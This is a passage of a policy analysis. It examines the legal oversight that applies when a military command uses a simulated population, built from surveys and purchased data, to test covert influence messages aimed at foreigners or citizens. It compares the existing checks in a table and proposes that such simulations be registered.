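Suppose a US military command builds a simulated population of a foreign country from old surveys, census figures and purchased phone data. Officers test 500 messages opposing a Chinese port project and choose the five that most change the simulated people's answers. They publish these messages, which are accurate but one-sided, on a news site that does not mention the military.

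American law would require the secretary to inform the ambassador before approving the operation, and the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of carrying it out. Nothing would require anyone to check whether the simulation was accurate. If one of the five messages falsely said that the port's builders were spreading disease, the case against the operation under international law would be stronger, but the American procedure would be the same.

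If the command simulated Americans and published messages for them, the legal limits on domestic propaganda and on secretly influencing Americans would be relevant. Both limits concern the messages, so neither would clearly apply if officers used the simulation only to learn which Americans might join a protest or which arguments would calm them.

| Mechanism | Foreign population | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
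| Outside clearance | The ambassador must know but has no veto | No equivalent check |
| Funding ban | None that clearly applies | Covers propaganda, but not the simulation alone |
| Ethics review | Unlikely if the work counts as an operation | The same |
| Notice to Congress | Required for the campaign | Would not make a banned campaign lawful |
| Anthropic's two contract limits | Would not apply | The surveillance limit might apply if the simulation used personal records |
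| EU AI Act, if a European government did this | Excludes military use | Covers police and civilian ministries, but not national security work |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | Excludes defense | Covers civilian agencies of countries that ratify it |
| International law | Applies if the campaign is coercive or breaks another specific rule | Human rights duties apply |
| Validity test | No specific legal requirement | No specific legal requirement |
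| Disclosure of the sponsor | No general requirement | The ban on secret influence applies |

Citizens have more protection, but most of it begins only when someone publishes a message. Before then, a command could build the simulation, fill it with bought data and test hundreds of falsehoods on it. If commands had to register a simulated population before first using it, an evaluator could check its accuracy and an inspector could see which messages officers had tried. Registration would also help foreigners, who cannot vote for the officials in charge and may never learn that the simulation exists.
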